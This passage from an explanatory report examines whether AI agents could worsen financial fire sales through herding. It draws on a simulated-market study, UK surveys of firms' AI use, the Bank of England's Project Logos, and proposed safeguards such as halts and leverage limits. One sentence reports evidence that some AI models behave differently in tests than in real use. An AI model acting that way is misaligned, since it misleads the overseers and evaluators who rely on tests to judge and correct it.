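None of the three episodes needed AI, or even two firms with the same software. The fire-sale mechanism is hard to dismiss because it has operated with much cruder tools, but these episodes cannot show that AI would make fire sales worse. People using ordinary statistics already held similar enough positions to cause serious trouble. AI adds to the danger only if it leads to more crowding, more borrowing or faster selling than would have occurred without it.

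### A simulated market with AI advisers

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, looked for such an effect in a simulated market. AI agents advise ordinary savers, choose their investments, check their risk and place their trades. The savers do not borrow, so the selling comes from automatic safety rules. Half of the agents reduce a client's shareholdings when the market becomes too volatile. Three in ten halve a client's shareholdings when the client's portfolio has dropped more than 15% from its peak. Both rules tend to trigger sales when the market falls. In a simplified version of the model, Kohli derives the same 1 / (1 − k) multiplier as in the bond example, with the strength of the safety rule in place of leverage.

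The market consists of twenty large US companies, and Kohli built its price movements from their daily returns between 1990 and 2022. Each agent's opinion of a share is partly common to all AI models, partly specific to one provider and partly tailored to the client. Kohli based the providers' sizes on worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when the largest provider had an 80.5% share, and took the overlap between models from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. The agents manage 5% of the market in the main version.

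When the agents managed 1% of the market, Kohli found that their own trading pushed the whole market down by more than 0.6% over five days only 1% of the time. That threshold was 1.4% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. The increase slows because Kohli assumed that doubling a sale less than doubles its effect on the price, so cascades tend to weaken. With proportional effects, as in the bond example, and safety rules for every client, the threshold rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share went from 5% to 20%.

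Speed also affected the size of the falls. The agents caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser with identical opinions, which reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

With one provider so dominant, the agents' opinions were about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many clients they had. Surprisingly, though, market-wide falls did not get worse when fewer providers served the market. Most opinions were about which shares to prefer, so an agent that bought one company's shares usually sold another's, and the market as a whole barely moved. Market-wide falls happened when the safety rules required many agents to reduce all their shareholdings at once.

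Kohli concludes that dependence on a few models causes crowding in individual shares instead. The simulation only modestly supports this. Agents that acted more boldly on their opinions pushed individual share prices further from where they would otherwise have been, and tailoring opinions more closely to each client reduced the crowding by 10% to 15%. But dividing clients evenly among providers reduced it by only 1% in the main version and 5% with the bolder agents. Across 240 simulated markets, a supervisor could not have predicted the danger of a market-wide fall from the providers' market shares, whereas an index based on the agents' total trading, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in that danger.

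Concentration mattered much more when a provider made a serious mistake. Kohli gave one provider's agents a falsely gloomy view of the market for five days. The market fell by about 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. If every provider received the same false news, the market fell by more than 1.2% however Kohli divided the clients. In this simulation, common models therefore do little harm while their assessments of individual shares differ, but they can move the whole market if their assessments of it are all wrongly pessimistic, which is closer to what the FPC described.

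Kohli also replayed past crises with AI agents managing 10% of the market. The agents made the 2020 crash 8.6 percentage points deeper. They made the 2008 crash 1.5 points shallower at its lowest point, because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom.

These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model leaves out bonds, including the core bond markets that the FPC gave as an example, and it has no investors who buy when prices fall. Its agents also follow fixed rules, so the simulation cannot show how real language models would behave in a panic.

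The remedies that worked made the agents trade at different times or in smaller amounts. Spreading trades over five days reduced the worst market-wide falls by 24%, and giving clients more varied safety settings reduced them by 52%. Capping the agents' total trading once it passed a threshold also helped, but the strictest cap applied on more than half of all days. Combining all three, with a looser cap that applied on fewer than 1% of days, reduced the falls by 63% at no measurable cost to clients. In one harsher test, where other traders withdrew more under stress, one of three simulated markets collapsed without these measures, while all three stayed stable with them.

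Dividing clients among ten equal providers made no difference to market-wide falls. Adding random noise to the agents' opinions made the falls larger. At the strongest setting they were 12% larger, and constant trading left clients worse off by the equivalent of 2.3% a year.

The best remedy also depended on the safety rule. When every agent sold in response to volatility, varied settings reduced the falls by 65% and slower trading reduced them by 19%. This was because all the agents were reacting to the same rise in volatility, which slower trading could not prevent. When every agent sold after losses, slower trading reduced the falls by 34%, and varied settings made no clear difference.

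## How far financial firms use AI, and what the Bank is doing

The AI agents in Kohli's simulation place their own trades, which is still rare at real financial firms in the UK. The best evidence is a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run every two years. The latest edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October.

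DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey of 196 firms, 105 of which answered the detailed questions about AI agents. Of those 105, 80% used agents to support decisions that people made, 46% had agents that could act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that could act more freely but needed a person's approval for certain steps. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could decide on an action and carry it out with little human involvement at the time.

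Firms mostly used these agents for office work and coding. At most 9% used them, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, which presumably includes granting loans.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Traders don't expect agents to replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026). Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, but their view fits the survey.

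The FPC reached a similar judgement in November 2026. Business Quarter reported that the committee thought the use of AI agents in systemically important functions was limited so far, and wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority.

### What the low figures leave out

The herding argument also applies when AI only gives advice. Two pension funds that follow the same model's advice will sell together even if a person approves each sale. The 80% of firms that use agents for advice may therefore matter more than the 2% that give them broad autonomy, depending on how often people overrule the advice.

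Firms also already use older kinds of AI to trade. Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at the Sintra forum where Breeden also spoke, said that models drive a large share of trading in shares, currencies and the most heavily traded government bonds. These models include high-frequency strategies that rely heavily on machine learning. A firm that uses a neural network to help set its prices could truthfully report that no AI agent executes its trades.

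Counting systems has a similar limitation, because some systems affect markets much more than others. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that operations and IT made up about 31% of the AI systems in the survey, up from around 22% in 2024, and that no other area exceeded 11%. Trading and lending therefore account for a modest share of systems. But one credit model at a large bank can set the terms of many loans, while a dozen systems for summarising meetings may not affect markets at all. Use is also very uneven. Almost half of the firms had ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten heaviest users had 43% of the total.

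The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of firms used AI. The 2026 figure was 86%, though the regulators warned against comparing the years too closely because the respondents and the scope had changed. The type of AI firms use has changed more. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, made up 17% of uses. In 2026, generative AI made up 56% of systems. These categories aren't identical, but firms are moving towards models that few of them could build themselves.

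### How much firms share suppliers

Outside suppliers provided 39% of AI systems in 2026, up from 33% two years earlier. Among the systems firms rated highly important, the share rose from 35% to 53%. This is some of the survey's best support for the FPC's concern, although two firms that buy from outside may buy quite different products.

The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in the survey. This concentration suggests a risk that one outage could disrupt many firms. It is less relevant to herding, because two banks can rent computers from the same company and run unrelated credit models on them.

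The evidence of concentration among the models themselves is weaker. The Bank and the FCA set up the AI Consortium, a group of experts from industry and academia. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), its members reported concentration in both models and computing, with few alternatives, based on a survey of their own professional network.

Firms also know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reported that 24% of firms said they had deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they developed themselves, and that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. This matters most for the FPC's claim about lending, because every bank that accepts the vendor's word can miss the same flaw in a popular credit model.

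The other conditions for a cascade in the Bank's argument, crowding and borrowing, already exist in some markets. In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Bank described hedge funds that borrow fairly heavily and follow similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. Market contacts suggested that hedge funds had helped to push up French bond yields, and so push down prices, by reducing their leverage. The effect on gilts was limited. There is no good evidence that AI is responsible for the crowding or the borrowing.

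### Why the danger is hard to see

Suppose a fund manager reads an AI summary of inflation figures, talks to a colleague, checks the fund's risk limit and sells £20 million of gilts. The trade record includes the bond, the price and the time, but not the summary. The manager may not know how much the summary affected the decision. Even a record that identified a fund's trading program would not show which language model had helped write the program.

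If fifty managers did the same, the price fall would look like an ordinary reaction to bad news. It might be one, since some of them would have sold anyway. To measure AI's contribution, a supervisor would need to know what each manager would have done without it.

Members of the AI Consortium also said that similar errors at many firms can build up slowly and may become apparent only when someone compares the firms, according to the Bank of England's minutes. An outage at a shared provider is easier to notice because it can disrupt firms within minutes. One suggestion was for firms to voluntarily report what their AI systems produce. This would help a supervisor spot twenty models making the same recommendation, but firms might not want to reveal the output of a profitable model. Many would also have to improve their records first, because only about half of surveyed firms reported ongoing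 monitoring of their AI systems.

### Project Logos

The Bank is helping to build a simulated market because there is so little to observe in real ones. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, launched the project in June 2026 with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Agents based on language models will act as portfolio managers in the simulated market, according to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). Researchers will study how the agents interpret information, divide up their money and respond to constraints over time, and will compare them with simulated managers that follow fixed rules.

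Comparing the language models with rule-based managers is important because a falling market can make almost anyone sell. If both groups sell after the same shock, the cause may be a shared risk limit. If only the language models sell together, the cause is more likely to be how they read the news. Researchers could then change one thing at a time, for example by giving different instructions to agents that use the same model, and see whether the selling becomes less synchronised.

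Project Logos also aims to examine whether the agents amplify stress and to explore ways of changing their behaviour, according to the BIS's poster. The work on stress could fill a gap, since earlier experiments on AI herding mostly tested calm conditions.

The project has no results yet. The BIS lists it as ongoing and plans to produce a working prototype and a report, and Business Quarter said on 27 November that the research was still under way. The results will have limits. The project is about choosing investments, so it will reveal little about lending, and its language models may behave differently from the neural networks that high-frequency traders build in-house. Breeden also mentioned evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

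### The dispute with the Treasury Committee

In a January 2026 report, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach and called on it and the FCA to run stress tests specifically on AI. They also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of the year, which would let financial regulators oversee them directly.

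In the April reply, Breeden agreed that stress testing was valuable but did not promise a separate test for AI. Regulation Tomorrow says the MPs published the reply on the 16th. The Bank was working through scenarios for AI's effect on the economy and core markets, and adding AI to various cyber and operational tests. It was also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of herding. The FPC had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

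Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the testing would focus on herding. The Bank planned to study herding among simulated traders, although the MPs had asked about the readiness of real firms.

The Bank can test real firms together in a system-wide exploratory scenario. It presents banks, insurers and funds with the same hypothetical crisis and studies how they behave over several rounds as they learn of one another's actions. If twenty funds each planned to sell the same bond, they could discover the overlap during the exercise instead of during a real crisis.

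In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that officials were discussing AI turmoil as an option for the next exercise. A person familiar with the discussions said officials had not decided anything. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in AI valuations and a setback to the technology's development. This does not test the herding argument, because AI companies' shares could crash even if no bank or fund used AI. To test it, firms would need to run their actual models on the imaginary crisis, because managers could easily be wrong about what a model would recommend.

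The MPs made more progress on suppliers. The Treasury has since designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and regulators were due to start overseeing them on 13 July, according to Wraight. None of the four is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The oversight also covers only resilience, so it may prevent a shared outage but will not make firms' models produce different outputs.

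The Bank is doing more research than "wait and see" suggests, but Breeden's letter left open whether firms would need new safeguards. Leaving this open is reasonable while few AI agents trade. However, the current system-wide exercise will not finish until 2027, and an AI version would probably take longer. Firms could give agents much more freedom in that time.

### What the proposed tools would do

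Some of the Bank's work aims to make each firm more careful. It contributed to the Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, which cover matters such as testing and management oversight. These practices could help a bank find a flaw in a credit model, but they would do less to stop many careful funds from all selling the same bond.

A market-wide trading halt acts on the fire sale itself, the last step in the chain. It gives people time to check their models and buyers time to find money. But it does not repay anyone's debt, so the fund in the earlier example, whose leverage had risen from 10 to 11, would still need to sell £9 million of bonds when trading resumed, unless it had raised capital or the price had recovered. A halt would also prevent a pension fund that needed cash from selling, and traders who saw a halt coming might hurry to sell before it began.

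Adrian warned that trading halts may be less effective in fragmented markets and in over-the-counter markets, where buyers and sellers deal with each other directly rather than on an exchange. Gilts mostly trade over the counter, so halts may be weakest in the kind of core bond market that the FPC singled out.

A kill switch could stop just the AI traders, but someone would have to decide which ones. Breeden suggested such guardrails for faulty models, but agents can herd even when each is working as its owner intended. Some agents might also be buying, as Kohli's were before the low point of the simulated 2008 crisis.

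Building public-policy goals into AI agents would take effect earlier, when agents that receive the same signal decide how to respond. For example, a fund might tell its agent to sell more slowly when the market is already falling. This could lose the fund's clients money, because other sellers would get out first at better prices. Few funds would volunteer, so regulators would probably have to impose the goal on everyone and find a way to check that agents followed it.

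A common goal could also create a new kind of herding. If every agent had to stop selling gilts after a 5% fall in a day, an agent that saw a 4% fall would have good reason to sell immediately. Firms would need different rules, like the varied safety settings that helped in Kohli's simulation.

Limits on leverage are a more familiar tool. They target forced selling, so regulators don't need to know whether AI caused the crowding. In the example with eighty funds, halving leverage prevented most of the extra fall, but this assumed that the funds still held £8 billion of bonds, which would require twice as much capital from their owners. If the owners added no capital, the funds could hold only half as many bonds. The total fall after a 1% shock would then be about 1.2%, but someone else would have to buy the other £4 billion of bonds. In the gilt market, this could raise the government's borrowing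 costs.

Regulators could also adjust the limit, keeping it tight in calm periods and loosening it in a crisis. If they raised it from 10 to 11 right after the 1% shock, none of the eighty funds would have to sell. But the funds' lenders would have less protection if the price fell again, and might demand repayment even if regulators allowed the extra borrowing. A British limit would also do little about funds that borrow abroad, and the hedge funds that worried the Bank in November operate in several countries' bond markets.
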